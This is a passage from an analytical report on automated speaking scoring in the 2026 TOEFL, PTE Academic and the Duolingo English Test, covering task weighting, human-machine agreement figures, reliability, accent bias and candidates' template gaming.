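The old speaking section took about 15 minutes and gave candidates time to prepare. In one task they gave an opinion, and in the other three they spoke about something they had just read or heard, such as a short lecture. *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS* (Ren and Blackhurst, 2026), a report published by the rival test IELTS, compares the old and new versions. The new section has no preparation time and no summary tasks. It has 11 items and takes about eight minutes, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026).

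In seven of the items, the candidate hears a sentence and repeats it exactly. The sentences in ETS's sample are announcements for visitors to a zoo, each with a picture. The first has six words and the last has 13. An exact, fully intelligible repetition earns 5 points. A repetition with a small slip that leaves the meaning intact earns 4, and one that keeps most of the content but loses the original meaning earns 3.

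The other four items form an interview. A recorded interviewer says they are studying city life and asks where the candidate lives. The interviewer then asks for opinions with reasons, ending with whether city governments should create more parks. Candidates have 45 seconds for each answer. The format resembles a conversation, and the interviewer praises the candidate's "good points" before the last question, but the recorded questions and reactions are the same whatever the candidate says.

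ETS took these tasks from TOEFL Essentials, a shorter test it developed around 2021. It had tried out new speaking and writing tasks on 570 learners and dropped several types because they were hard to deliver or score. Manna and colleagues do not say which types ETS dropped, or whether humans or software had difficulty scoring them, so it is unclear how much automated scoring influenced the choice of tasks.

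Removing the summaries also matters for scoring. Wang and Min found that machines score content better when an answer is based on a source, but the new interview relies entirely on candidates' own experiences and opinions. ETS now uses software for most of the scoring, yet it has removed the tasks whose content software scores best.

### How much the repeated sentences count

Each of the 11 answers earns 0 to 5 points, so repetition supplies up to 35 of the 55 raw points, or 64%, and the interview up to 20. ETS then converts the total to a band from 1 to 6, in steps of a half, using a method called weighted equipercentile linking. This weighting does not appear to give the interview extra weight. Manna and colleagues describe a conversion of the total raw score, and the weights in the method they cite apply to candidates, to make groups who took different versions of the test statistically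 comparable. The linking then matches totals that have the same rank in their groups, to correct for slight differences in difficulty between versions.

Points from repetition and from the interview are therefore interchangeable. Suppose two candidates take the same version of the test. One earns 33 points for repetition and 11 for the interview, an average of under 3 per interview answer. The other earns 26 and 18. Both total 44 and receive the same speaking band, though the second is much better at explaining and defending an opinion.

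The maximum number of points is only part of the story, since a task on which everyone does equally well can't separate candidates. A better measure of a task's weight is its share of the variation in total scores. With standard deviations $s_R$ for the repetition total and $s_I$ for the interview total, and a correlation $r$ between them:

$$\text{repetition's share}=\frac{s_R^2+r\,s_R\,s_I}{s_R^2+s_I^2+2\,r\,s_R\,s_I}$$

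In an invented example, the standard deviation across all candidates is 6 points for repetition and 4 for the interview, and the two scores correlate at .8. Repetition then accounts for 61% of the variance in total scores, close to its 64% share of the points. If most applicants to a selective university repeat nearly everything correctly, the standard deviations in that group might be 2 and 3 and the correlation .5. Repetition's share of the variance would then drop to 37%, and the interview would account for most of the differences between applicants. The real shares depend on figures for each task, but the example shows that "64% repetition" may be too high for strong applicants and about right for candidates in general.

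### What the engine measures and what humans still do

Manna and colleagues do not call the 2026 engine SpeechRater, but ETS's *The SpeechRater Service* lists TOEFL iBT among the tests that use it. They give examples of its measurements for each task. For the interview, these can be set against what ETS requires for the top mark:

| Requirement for 5 points | Measurements ETS lists |
|---|---|
| Answer is on topic and well elaborated | No direct measurement; the nearest are coherence and the use of connectives |
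| Good conversational pace, natural pauses | Speaking rate, length of runs without a pause, number of pauses and hesitations |
| Easily intelligible; rhythm and intonation convey meaning | Correct pronunciation, natural rhythm and stress |
| Range of accurate grammar and vocabulary | Variety and rarity of words, grammaticality, few errors |

For repetition, the engine uses similar measurements of fluency and intelligibility, plus the number of correctly repeated words and the similarity to the original sentence. These measurements fit the task well, with some exceptions. For example, one of the zoo sentences, 12 words long, tells visitors not to feed the animals. A candidate who leaves out "not" repeats 11 of the 12 words but reverses the instruction. Under ETS's criteria, that should lower the score more than leaving out "the", but a simple count of repeated words would treat the two errors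 alike.

ETS's documents are inconsistent about how many answers humans mark. In the teachers' guide, ETS says that its engine will score the speaking answers and that humans train and oversee it. Manna and colleagues write that human markers step in when the engine "lacks confidence or encounters difficulty" and regularly review a random sample. But a few paragraphs later, they write that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses. TOEFL Resources concluded from the manual that humans will mark only some answers, which is the most natural reading. The conflicting sentence is in a description of how ETS trains and supervises human markers, much of which also applies to ETS's other tests, so it may refer only to the answers that humans mark. Ren and Blackhurst also found that ETS had not published how much of the marking humans do.

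Sending doubtful answers to humans, as Cambridge also does, works only if the engine flags the answers it is likely to score wrongly. A noisy recording is easy to flag, but a fluent answer to the wrong question may go unflagged, particularly if the engine doesn't measure relevance.

### The agreement and reliability figures

To check the engine, ETS had two humans mark each of 1,521 speaking answers. The engine's scores correlated at .89 with the average of the two human marks, and the two sets of human marks correlated at .96 with each other. These results easily meet the usual conditions for using machine scores alongside human ones.

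In the new test, however, machine scores mostly replace human marks, and for that ETS recommends about .95 on its newer statistic, the proportional reduction in mean squared error. The published figures allow a rough estimate of it. The average of two marks that correlate at .96 has a reliability of about .98, which puts the ceiling at √.98, or .99. Dividing .89 by .99 gives .90 as the engine's estimated correlation with the true score, and the newer statistic can be at most the square of that:

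$$\left(\frac{.89}{.99}\right)^2\approx .81$$

For single answers, the engine falls clearly short of .95. The value for the whole section is probably higher, because the speaking band comes from 11 answers and random errors partly cancel across them. How much higher depends on how many of the engine's errors repeat throughout a candidate's test. ETS could calculate this from the section scores of candidates whose answers both humans and the engine marked.

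The .89 figure also combines repetition and interview answers. The correlation of .96 between human markers is unusually high for speech, probably because two people can easily agree on which words of a known sentence are missing. If the sample had the same mix as the test, nearly two thirds of it was repetition. The engine could score those answers very well, score the interview noticeably worse, and still reach .89 overall. A separate figure for the interview would be more useful to a university.

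In a field test, ETS reports, the speaking section had a reliability of .94, the highest of the four sections. The standard error of measurement is 0.22 of a band, so a candidate's true level is very likely within about 0.44 of the score, which is nearly one half-band step. A university that requires 4.5 for speaking will therefore reject some applicants with 4.0 who speak no worse than some of those it admits.

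The repeated sentences contribute a good deal to that .94. If all 11 items were equally correlated with each other, the formula for combining tasks implies that the four interview questions alone would have a reliability of about .85. Adding the seven sentences, which take a few seconds each, raises it to .94. But the .94 is a coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently candidates perform across the items of one test. Scores on seven items of the same type tend to correlate, as do scores on four questions about the same topic. Alpha doesn't measure how much a candidate's score depends on the interview topic or the day of the test. It also rises if an engine marks someone's vowels down in every answer.

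ETS used a statistical check to find speaking tasks on which men and women of equal ability score differently. It flagged 10 of 189, about 5%, compared with under 1% of the other tasks. ETS's test developers reviewed the flagged tasks and found no bias in their content, but a content review would not detect bias in the scoring. As evidence that the engine scores first-language groups fairly, Manna and colleagues cite an internal memo, which reports no unfair disadvantage for the major groups in the field test.

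### The dispute over repetition and relevance

Ren and Blackhurst argue that the new TOEFL measures something different from the old one, and that nobody should treat the two versions' scores as equivalent. The owners of IELTS, who compete with ETS for the same candidates, have an obvious interest in this conclusion. The argument relies on public documents and earlier comparisons of the tests, so readers can check much of it.

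They object that candidates who repeat a sentence have no message of their own to put into words. The task requires attention, memory and accurate pronunciation, but the speaker does not decide what to say or adapt it to a listener. Critics made the same complaint about PhonePass and Versant, earlier automated tests that also used repetition. ETS's *Inside the TOEFL iBT Updates* (April 2026) does not mention the IELTS report, but it argues that a listener has to decode a sentence and then rebuild it, and that people with a better command of English can do this with longer sentences.

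The two positions are compatible. Few learners could repeat 13 words purely as sounds, so the task probably draws on grammar and vocabulary, but it doesn't require them to think of something to say. ETS accepts that repetition measures only "foundational" skills, and pairs it with the interview for that reason. The disagreement is about how much each task should count, and the scoring weakens ETS's case because the interview, which tests communication, supplies only 20 of the 55 points.

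ETS also argues that many short, varied tasks are more efficient than one long one because they give more information in less time. Its example is a writing test that consists of one hour-long essay, marked from 1 to 5. Such a test samples only one kind of writing, even though it looks authentic, and a good writer who draws an unlucky topic will score lower. The gain in reliability from the repeated sentences supports ETS's argument, but an efficient test can still leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure. No speaking task in the new test requires students to take in a lecture or a text and then talk about it, as the old section did, although students do this constantly.

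ETS's best evidence is a study at the University of Hawai'i, in which repetition scores correlated at .84 with performance on classroom speaking tasks. If that result holds up, repetition is a good *predictor* of academic speaking. Ren and Blackhurst have no candidate data to counter it; they show what the tasks require, but not that any candidate gets the wrong score. But a correlation measured before candidates have adapted to a test may not last. Repeating sentences is easy to practice, and hours of practice could raise someone's repetition score without making them any better at speaking in a seminar. ETS will need to repeat the comparison with people who have prepared for the 2026 test.

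Ren and Blackhurst's criticism of the scoring is harder to dismiss. An interview answer must be on topic and well elaborated to earn full marks, yet the engine's listed measurements include neither quality. They say that the scores may therefore favour correct language over what the candidate communicates, and that it is hard to tell how far human markers make up for this. They do not say that this makes the scores invalid. ETS's article explains the tasks but not how the engine judges relevance.

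Manna and colleagues list similarity to the question among the measurements for both of the longer writing tasks, so its absence from the interview list is probably not an accident. They present their lists as examples, though, and SpeechRater has measured content for years, so the engine may use content measurements that they left out. The high overall correlation doesn't show whether the engine measures the relevance of interview answers, since most fluent candidates also stay on topic.

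ETS could test this by taking interview answers that human markers gave 5 points, pairing each with a question from a different interview, and running them through the engine. A human would give the mismatched answers very low marks. If the engine still gave them about 5 and did not refer them to a human, Ren and Blackhurst would be right about relevance.

Most of the other evidence is still to come. Manna and colleagues, writing before the launch, list studies of generalisation, explanation, extrapolation and utilisation as future work, but universities have to set minimum scores now. For two years ETS is printing a comparable total on the old 0 to 120 scale beside each new score, which makes it easy to keep an old minimum. Ren and Blackhurst warn against relying on old conversion tables, and their comparison of the tasks is enough to support that warning. A university that set its speaking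 minimum when candidates had to summarise lectures can convert the number, but the new score does not show whether an applicant can summarise a lecture.

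## PTE Academic: a machine-scored test that added human markers in 2025

Pearson launched PTE Academic in 2009, and *Automated Scoring of English Language Skills to Achieve High Reliability, High Efficiency* (Suzuki, 2018) billed it as the world's first high-stakes test of academic English with fully automatic scoring. Pearson later added human markers, at a time when its competitor ETS was removing them from most TOEFL speaking scores. Candidates take the test at a test centre in about two hours. They get a score from 10 to 90 for each of the four skills and for the test overall.

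### What the engine compares each answer with

The speech engine comes from Ordinate, the technology behind the Versant tests, which Pearson now also calls Versant. Pearson (2019) lists aviation schools and the US Department of Homeland Security among the tests' users. To adapt the technology to academic English, Pearson collected nearly 400,000 spoken answers from more than 10,000 people, and human markers scored them. People also transcribed answers word for word, noting slips and restarts, to train the speech recogniser.

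The engine gives most speaking answers separate scores for content, oral fluency and pronunciation. Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* (2025) sets out the scales, and Suzuki's slides show some of the comparisons behind them:

| Score | Scale | How the engine reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Content, reading aloud or repeating a sentence | 0 to 3 for repeating; varies with length for reading | Compares the words it recognises with the original |
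| Content, longer answers | 0 to 6 | Predicts the mark a human would give for what the candidate said |
| Oral fluency | 0 to 5 | Compares the lengths of pauses and speech sounds with those of native speakers, then predicts a human mark |
| Pronunciation | 0 to 5 | Measures sounds, syllables and phrases, then predicts a human mark |

The content scale for repeating a sentence is coarse. Candidates earn 3 points for all the words in the right order and 2 for at least half of them, so someone who drops one word out of 12 gets the same content score as someone who drops six. Reading aloud is scored more strictly, and every wrong, missing or added word counts as an error. In both tasks, if the recogniser misidentifies a correctly spoken word, the test scores it as the candidate's mistake.

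The top fluency score, 5 points, requires speech without a single hesitation, repetition or false start. For pronunciation, 5 points require vowels and consonants that "regular speakers of the language" understand easily. The scoring engine takes hundreds of measurements from an answer. It learned in training how much each should count, without Pearson specifying which features of speech matter, and nobody outside the company can check those weights.

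Pearson argues that scoring the three qualities separately prevents a halo effect, in which fluent speech leads to lenient marking of poor grammar. But the scores aren't fully separate. An answer that scores 0 for content also gets no points for fluency or pronunciation, and poor pronunciation can lower the content score if it causes recognition errors.

### The published figures

The most detailed human-machine figures are in Suzuki's slides from August 2018, for a sample of 158, presumably test takers:

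| What humans and the engine scored | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pronunciation | .81 |
| Fluency | .82 |
| Vocabulary | .90 |
| Content | .92 |
| Accuracy | .95 |
| Speaking overall | .96 |

Pearson's publicity shows the last of these, .96, next to a count of more than 400,000 spoken responses that both humans and the engine scored. Pearson used those responses to build the scoring models. The correlation comes from a sample of 158 people, though a reader could easily think it comes from all 400,000 responses. The sample is still big enough for an overall estimate, with a margin of error that puts the pronunciation correlation between about .75 and .86. But if those 158 people came from dozens of language backgrounds, as the training sample did, the figures can't show whether the engine was equally accurate for each.

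The engine agreed with humans least on pronunciation and fluency, the two scores that Pearson still assigns by machine alone. Wang and Min found the opposite pattern across the literature, with machines scoring delivery best and content much worse. Pearson's high figure for content may come partly from reading and repeating tasks, where the engine only has to match words. The lower figure for pronunciation may come partly from inconsistent human marking, which limits how closely any engine can agree with the markers. Without the correlation between human markers, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the engine.

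Suzuki gives the speaking section a reliability of .91, against .88 for TOEFL and .83 to .86 for IELTS at the time. Pearson's *PTE Academic Institution Score Guide* (2024) has a newer figure, .95, but that is for the whole test, on data from 2021 and 2022. For speaking, it gives the average measurement error in 2019:

| CEFR level | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in speaking score, in points | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 9.6 |

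Speaking had the largest error of the four skills at every level. A candidate at B2 who scores 60 for speaking has a true score between about 49 and 71, with 95% certainty. For an overall score of 60, the range is about 54 to 66. A university that sets a separate speaking minimum is therefore relying on a much less precise score than the overall one.

The same PTE score can also represent different levels of ability in different skills. In July 2025 Pearson updated its estimates of how PTE scores correspond to IELTS bands, and it now lists each skill separately. By these estimates, a score of 58 corresponds to IELTS 7.0 in listening but only 6.0 in speaking. A university that requires 58 in every skill may not realize that it is setting a lower standard for speaking than for listening.

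### Memorised templates

A template is a memorised answer with gaps, which the candidate fills with a few words from whatever question comes up. The Pearson report *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes templates for summarising lectures and describing images. Some candidates decide beforehand which colours and numbers they will mention, whatever the picture shows.

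Software could overrate templated answers, as it could a recited speech in TOEFL, because the delivery is smooth. Only the content score could counter this, and a vague passage with the right keywords can seem relevant. Hughes and Clesham write that templates have improved so much that they are hard for both the engine and trained markers to spot, but that crude ones don't produce high-scoring answers.

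When candidates recite memorised answers, the score reflects what they have memorised. This breaks the explanation link in the validity argument, since the words no longer come from the candidate's own command of English. It also breaks the extrapolation link, because a student can't prepare a reply to a classmate's objection in advance. Hughes and Clesham report that some candidates also talk robotically, speed up or put on a British accent because coaches have told them that the software gives higher scores for it. Whether or not such tricks work, candidates spend time on them that they could have spent learning English. Pearson-funded research links this behaviour partly to Australia's demanding language requirements for permanent residence.

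Since 2022, Pearson has run a template detector on image descriptions, lecture summaries and essays. It compares each answer with known templates and measures the answer's original content and coherence. It then produces a number from 0 to 1, and at first any answer above a threshold automatically received a mark of zero. Pearson checked the version for spoken answers on 1,000 responses that two people had also judged. The two people agreed on 823, and the detector flagged none of those they had judged free of templates.

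That is reassuring about false accusations in clear cases, but the check left out the 177 answers on which the humans disagreed, where a fair decision is hardest. Hughes and Clesham also don't report how many templates the detector missed. Pearson set the threshold cautiously to avoid punishing honest candidates, so the detector probably missed a good number.

Pearson brought in more human markers because of those borderline answers. Hughes and Clesham announced that from 2024 humans would mark the content of image descriptions and lecture summaries alongside the engine, with a senior marker settling any disagreement. In a field test with 998 people, speaking scores with and without the human marks correlated at .95. This is weak evidence that the change makes little difference to honest candidates. Both sets of scores included the same machine scores for pronunciation and fluency, and a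 correlation would not reveal a general drop in scores.

The plan was also to show the markers a label from the detector, such as "Some evidence of gaming". The label helps them recognise unfamiliar templates, but it makes their judgement less independent of the machine they are checking. The markers did not see the labels in the field test, so the .95 does not reflect their effect.

### The changes of 7 August 2025

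In August 2025 Pearson extended human marking of content to seven of the test's 22 question types, four in speaking and three in writing. The engine and a human both score the content of each of these answers, and if their scores differ, a second human decides, according to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*. A candidate's answers go to different markers, who do not see the candidate's name or photograph. In its announcement of the changes, Pearson (2025) said it was combining AI with human experts to detect copied or unoriginal responses.

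Pearson also added two speaking tasks. In "Summarize Group Discussion", candidates listen to several people talking and report what they said. To get full marks for content, they must explain how the different points of view relate. In "Respond to a Situation", candidates speak as they would in a given situation, and the content mark depends on whether they achieve their aim in a suitable way. These tasks bring the test closer to university speech, although candidates still don't have to take part in a discussion.

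Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners* gives the average weight of each task in the speaking score (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding):

| Task | Share of speaking score | Who scores the content |
|---|---|---|
| Describe Image | 31% | Engine and human |
| Summarize Group Discussion | 19% | Engine and human |
| Repeat Sentence | 16% | Engine |
| Retell Lecture | 13% | Engine and human |
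| Respond to a Situation | 13% | Engine and human |
| Read Aloud | 9% | Engine |

Reading and repeating make up a quarter of the PTE score, while TOEFL now gives 64% of its raw points to repetition. Nearly a third of the PTE score comes from summarising speech the candidate has just heard. TOEFL dropped this kind of task a few months after Pearson added a second one.

These weights also give a rough estimate of how much of the score humans check. A longer answer can earn 6 points for content, 5 for fluency and 5 for pronunciation. If Pearson simply adds them, content supplies 6 of the 16 points in tasks that carry about three quarters of the speaking score, so humans would check roughly 28% of the whole and the engine alone would determine the other 72%. Humans have more influence over bad answers, because a content score of zero cancels the other two scores.

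Australia's Department of Home Affairs, in *Superior English*, warns visa applicants that the test has kept its name but that "the test and scores are different", although Pearson told candidates that the updated test was "almost exactly the same". Universities that set their minimum scores before August 2025 would be wise to check them again.

### Whether machine-only pronunciation scoring is fairer

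Machines alone still score pronunciation and fluency. Pearson presents this as a protection for candidates, telling them, "your accent will not affect your score".

Pearson's own criteria contradict that claim. The score guide describes pronunciation at the second-lowest level as having a "strong intrusive foreign accent", and at the level above it, listeners may have to adjust to the accent. In 2019 Pearson wrote that the machine will also give a low pronunciation score to a speaker whose very heavy accent would earn a low mark from typical human markers. Elsewhere the company is more careful. Pearson's *How do we keep language testing fair for everyone?* links to a definition of good pronunciation that accepts any regional variety to the extent that most regular speakers can easily understand it, and Pearson's *PTE Academic scoring* claims only that machine marking reduces the risk of human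 bias.

The more careful claim is partly right. An engine can't see a candidate's face, and its scores can't be affected by tiredness or memories of someone who sounded similar. If one marker dislikes Vietnamese accents, keeping that marker away from the pronunciation score protects Vietnamese candidates from that marker's bias. But the engine can still reproduce a prejudice shared by the markers who trained it, or repeat an error of its own in every answer, and nobody listens for either in ordinary scoring.

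Pearson (2019) says that the engine has learned more than 126 accents and treats them all equally. If 10,000 people were spread evenly across 126 languages, there would be only about 80 speakers of each, and the real numbers were surely uneven. Supporting the claim of equal treatment requires a comparison of human and machine scores for each group, which Pearson's white paper does not include.

The company says it checks for *differential item functioning*, where people of equal ability from different groups get different scores on a particular question. Testers often judge "equal ability" by total test score, which works when only one question is unfair. But if the engine marks a group down for pronunciation on every question, the group's totals fall too. The check then compares its members with weaker speakers and may find nothing wrong.

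Human marking of content may help people with unfamiliar accents. If the speech recogniser mistranscribes an answer that a person can understand, the marker can still give it a proper content score. The tasks that involve reading aloud and repeating sentences have no such safeguard. But a marker who listens to the recording also hears the accent and may let it influence the content mark, so Pearson has not entirely removed human reactions to accent from the score.

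When a candidate asks for a rescore, humans alone decide the result, with two markers for each extended answer and a third if they disagree. Pearson is therefore not quite right to tell candidates that a human will "never" mark pronunciation or fluency. It says that most rescored results stay close to the original and that noticeable differences are rare, but gives no figures. A breakdown of score changes by first language would be useful evidence about the scoring engine, even though people who ask for a rescore are not typical candidates.

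Adding a human pronunciation mark to every answer would bring back the prejudices that Pearson wants to avoid. Pearson could instead have listeners from several countries regularly mark an anonymous sample, and use the results to check the engine without changing candidates' scores. Such an audit would fit the advice of speakers at Pearson's own admissions summit, who wanted openness about how AI works in tests and humans accountable for decisions (Martin, 2026, *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital*).

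### The Louise Kennedy case

In August 2017 Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet with two degrees and a native speaker of English, said publicly that PTE Academic had kept her from getting an Australian visa. She scored 74 for speaking but needed 79, according to The New Daily's *Automated English test for visa applicants fails native speakers* (2017) and The Irish Times' *Irish vet fails oral English test for Australian visa*. She blamed a flaw in the software.

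Kennedy needed 79 to earn enough points for the visa. As an Irish citizen, she did not have to prove competent English, but applicants needed 60 points in total and she had 45 without a language test, according to SBS's *Irish vet fails oral English test for 'impossible' skilled visa application*. "Proficient" English was worth 10 points and "superior" English 20. Her 74 counted as proficient, which left her with 55. The Department of Home Affairs confirms that superior English then required 79 in every part of the test.

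Pearson denied that anything was wrong with the test or the software. Sasha Hampson, its head of English for Asia Pacific, said the government required only 65, Kennedy must have needed extra points for other reasons, and 74 was well within the range for a native speaker. In SBS's *PTE company*, Hampson added that native speakers should not expect a perfect score and that nerves on the day could affect anyone. Pearson offered Kennedy a free retake five weeks later. Kennedy was worried that her visa would run out, so she applied for one through her Australian husband instead, which cost 7,000 dollars rather than 3,670.

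One score can't show that the engine is biased against Irish accents. Kennedy may have hesitated, restarted sentences or described the pictures badly, and no human marks for her recordings are public. The gap could also be due to chance. Given Pearson's measurement errors for B2 and C1, someone whose true score was exactly 79 would get 74 or less about one time in five. To test for bias, Pearson would have to compare human and machine marks for many Irish speakers.

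The case does show that a fluent professional who has spoken English all her life can fall short of "superior" on this test. Hampson's defence implies the same, since if 74 is a normal score for a native speaker, a requirement of 79 excludes some native speakers. On that reading, the government's minimum was a bigger problem than the software. The case also gives reason to doubt that small differences near the top of the scale are a good measure of how well people communicate.

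A less famous complaint from the same week came from an Australian citizen who had grown up in Singapore and once read the news on the radio there. She got 90 for listening and writing but 62 for speaking, eight points too few to register as a nurse. Linguists often describe Singapore English as giving syllables more equal length than British English does, and Pearson's current fluency scale lists "syllabic timing" as a feature of limited fluency. It is unknown whether this lowered her score, but an engine that compares the lengths of a test taker's sounds with those of native speakers could penalise an established variety of English, depending on which native speakers Pearson chose.

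Australia has since raised the speaking requirement for superior English from 79 to 88 on the revised test, which has a maximum score of 90. In Pearson's 2019 data, speaking scores at the highest level had an average error of 9.6 points.

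## The Duolingo English Test, and whether test scores match speech at university

Candidates take the Duolingo English Test at home, at any time of day, in about an hour, and software scores all their spoken answers. The company launched the test in 2016, and by mid-2025 more than 5,900 academic programmes accepted it. Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues (2025), in *Duolingo English Test Technical Manual*, describe four speaking tasks:

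| Task | What the candidate does | Time to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Picture Description | Describes a photograph | 90 seconds |
| Extended Speaking | Recounts an experience or argues for a view, in reply to a written question | 90 seconds |
| Interactive Speaking | Answers spoken questions from an on-screen character, usually six to eight of them | 35 seconds each |
| Speaking Sample | Same as Extended Speaking, but longer | 3 minutes |

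In Interactive Speaking, unlike in TOEFL's interview, software chooses the follow-up questions according to what the candidate says and how well they say it. But candidates can't ask questions, and no speaking task requires them to talk about a text or a lecture. They do have to summarise a conversation between students, or between a student and a professor, but they type the summary and it counts towards writing.

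### What the scorer measures

Duolingo's scoring software, the Duo Speaking Scorer, is a feature-based scorer, although neural networks produce some of its measurements. The manual gives an example for each of the six qualities it covers:

| Quality | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|
| Content | Similarity in meaning between question and answer |
| Coherence | A rating from 0 to 6, predicted by a language model trained on experts' ratings |
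| Vocabulary | Share of words at CEFR level C1 or above |
| Grammar | Average depth of the sentence structure |
| Fluency | Words per second |
| Pronunciation | The speech recogniser's confidence in its transcript |

To compare meanings, the software turns the question and the answer into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, $q$ for the question and $a$ for the answer:

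$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\sum q_i a_i}{\sqrt{\sum q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum a_i^2}}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. A question at (3, 4) and an answer at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or .96. An answer at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. A high similarity suggests that the candidate stayed on topic, but not that the argument was good, and someone who kept rewording the question would probably get a high value too. For Interactive Speaking, the scorer also counts how many expected points the candidate covered, which is closer to what a human marker would do. ETS lists no direct measure of relevance for its interview, so Duolingo's documented measures cover content better.

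Humans write the marking criteria, choose the photographs, review AI-drafted questions and check recordings of the sessions for cheating. They also rate sample answers, which Duolingo uses to train and test the scorer. These raters must have taught English to adults for at least five years, and Duolingo recruits speakers of a range of English varieties from different countries.

Across 1,922 test sessions, machine scores correlated at .84 with human ratings, while two humans' ratings of individual answers correlated at .85. Naismith and colleagues conclude from these similar figures that the scorer gives the same qualities the same weight as the raters do, but correlations can't show this, because a scorer that relied too much on speaking speed could still agree closely with the raters.

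The comparison is also uneven because the human-machine figure uses each session's average of one or two ratings, and an average of two contains less random error than a single rating. If a single rating has a reliability of .85, the scorer's proportional reduction in mean squared error is at most .84² ÷ .85, or about .83. That is close to the estimate for TOEFL's engine, and both are below the .95 that ETS recommends when machine scores replace human ones.

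Speaking scores are consistent from one sitting to the next. Duolingo compared the scores of candidates who took the test twice within seven days, weighting the sample to resemble first-time candidates in general. The two speaking scores correlated at .94. This is a stricter check than the one behind TOEFL's .94, because Duolingo's candidates answered new questions on a different occasion. But the same software scored the same voice both times, so the check can't reveal an error that the software repeats in every answer.

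The speaking score has a standard error of measurement of 5.7 points on a scale from 10 to 160, so a candidate who scores 110 very likely has a true score between 99 and 121. Speaking is the only one of the four skill scores that predicts its own skill better than the overall score does. A university therefore has a statistical reason to set a separate minimum for speaking, but not for reading, writing or listening.

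Agreement with IELTS is lower. Among 1,943 people who took both tests within 90 days of each other, the two speaking scores correlated at .68, so they shared a little under half their variation. Measurement error in both tests explains some of the difference. The tasks may explain more, since IELTS candidates talk to a human examiner.

### A model built to score intelligibility

A recogniser's confidence in its transcript is only a rough guide to pronunciation, because it depends on the voices the recogniser was trained on. *Developing an Automatic Pronunciation Scorer* (Cai, Naismith and colleagues, 2025, *Language Learning*) describes a model meant to score how intelligible speakers are, regardless of how native they sound. All six researchers work for Duolingo.

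They collected 2,624 speech samples of about 30 seconds each from 1,312 test takers, including 138 people from several parts of the world whose first language was English. Four expert raters marked the samples from 1 to 6, corresponding to CEFR levels A1 to C2, using the CEFR's descriptions of sounds, stress and intonation, and overall control of pronunciation. When two raters marked the same sample, they agreed well, with a kappa of .85.

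These marks measure intelligibility only indirectly, because the raters did not write down what they heard. They gave one overall judgement, which also covered how well the speaker articulated individual sounds. An experienced English teacher may also understand words that a first-year student would miss.

The model has no script of what a candidate intended to say, so it uses a transcript from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Whisper tends to correct slips and leave out hesitations, and the model treats the resulting text as the intended one. Software splits this text into segments of 10 to 35 words, matches each to its stretch of audio and works out which speech sounds the words should contain. The model compares these with the sounds in the recording and combines the results into a score for each word and segment. The final score is an average of the segment scores, in which longer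 segments count for more.

If a candidate tries to say "cheap" but it comes out as "sheep", the model can detect the wrong sound if Whisper transcribes the word as "cheap". If Whisper transcribes it as "sheep", the sounds match the transcript and the model misses the error. Whisper may also mistranscribe a word that the candidate said correctly, so that the model checks the speech against the sounds of the wrong word. Cai and colleagues say that their reference sounds come from diverse speakers and allow for natural variation. But the model still measures distance from expected sounds, so its fairness to different accents depends on which variation it has learned to accept.

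The model agreed with the human ratings better than the older methods did:

| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| "Goodness of pronunciation", an older measure of how likely each expected sound is | .66 |
| Duolingo's model, trained on Mandarin speakers reading aloud | .71 |
| Whisper's confidence in its transcript | .72 |
| Microsoft's pronunciation score | .75 |
| Microsoft's score for rhythm and intonation | .77 |
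| Duolingo's model, trained on Duolingo's ratings | .82 |
| A second human rater | .86 |

The training data made a large difference, since the same design reached only .71 when trained on the read-aloud recordings, which were shorter and came from speakers of one language. The comparison with Microsoft is less fair, because Microsoft's software had not been trained on ratings by Duolingo's raters. The .82 may also be a little high. Each person contributed two samples, and Cai and colleagues describe dividing the data at random for training and testing. If they divided it by sample and not by person, many of the voices in the test data were also in the training data.

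To look for bias, they fitted this equation for each group of speakers:

$$F=b_0+b_1G+b_2\theta+\varepsilon$$

Here $F$ is the machine's pronunciation score and $\theta$ the human rating, both in standard deviations. $G$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. The important number is $b_1$, the gap in machine scores between group members and other people with the same human rating. It is negative when the machine scores group members lower.

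The researchers found no clear bias by gender, but negative bias for two of the 14 language groups, including speakers of Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Bengali. Human raters gave these speakers somewhat lower marks on average in the training data, and the researchers suspect that the model learned to associate their way of speaking with low marks. Each group had only 78 to 138 people, so the analysis could easily miss a gap of less than about a tenth of a standard deviation. The groups are also broad. One covers Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian and Romanian, and the "Slavic" group includes Uzbek, a Turkic language.

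The model also gave lower scores to people on Windows computers than to Mac users with the same human ratings, although the type of computer should not affect a pronunciation score. All the methods showed this gap, but Duolingo's showed the largest. Mac recordings had less background noise on average, and their speakers had higher human ratings by about half a standard deviation. Random error in the human ratings makes the adjustment for ability incomplete, which would by itself create a small gap of perhaps 0.07 of a standard deviation.

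Cai and colleagues wrote that Duolingo would have to address the model's limitations before using it in the real test. Duolingo now says its operational grader uses an extended and updated version of the model. To reduce bias, Duolingo balanced the training data across devices and languages, simulated different recording conditions and added more accented speech. Its announcement includes no bias figures for the new version.

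Publishing those figures would fit Duolingo's own rules. *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards* (Burstein, 2025) sets out four principles: validity and reliability, fairness, privacy and security, and accountability and transparency. As Naismith and colleagues summarise them, the standards commit Duolingo to unbiased scoring that agrees closely with human marks, and to training data that represents the people who take the test. Duolingo must also comply with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and document and share how it uses AI. The company checks its own compliance. The article on the first version of the model is a good example of this transparency because it reports results unflattering to Duolingo, but candidates now get scores from a later version.

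### University listeners and Duolingo scores

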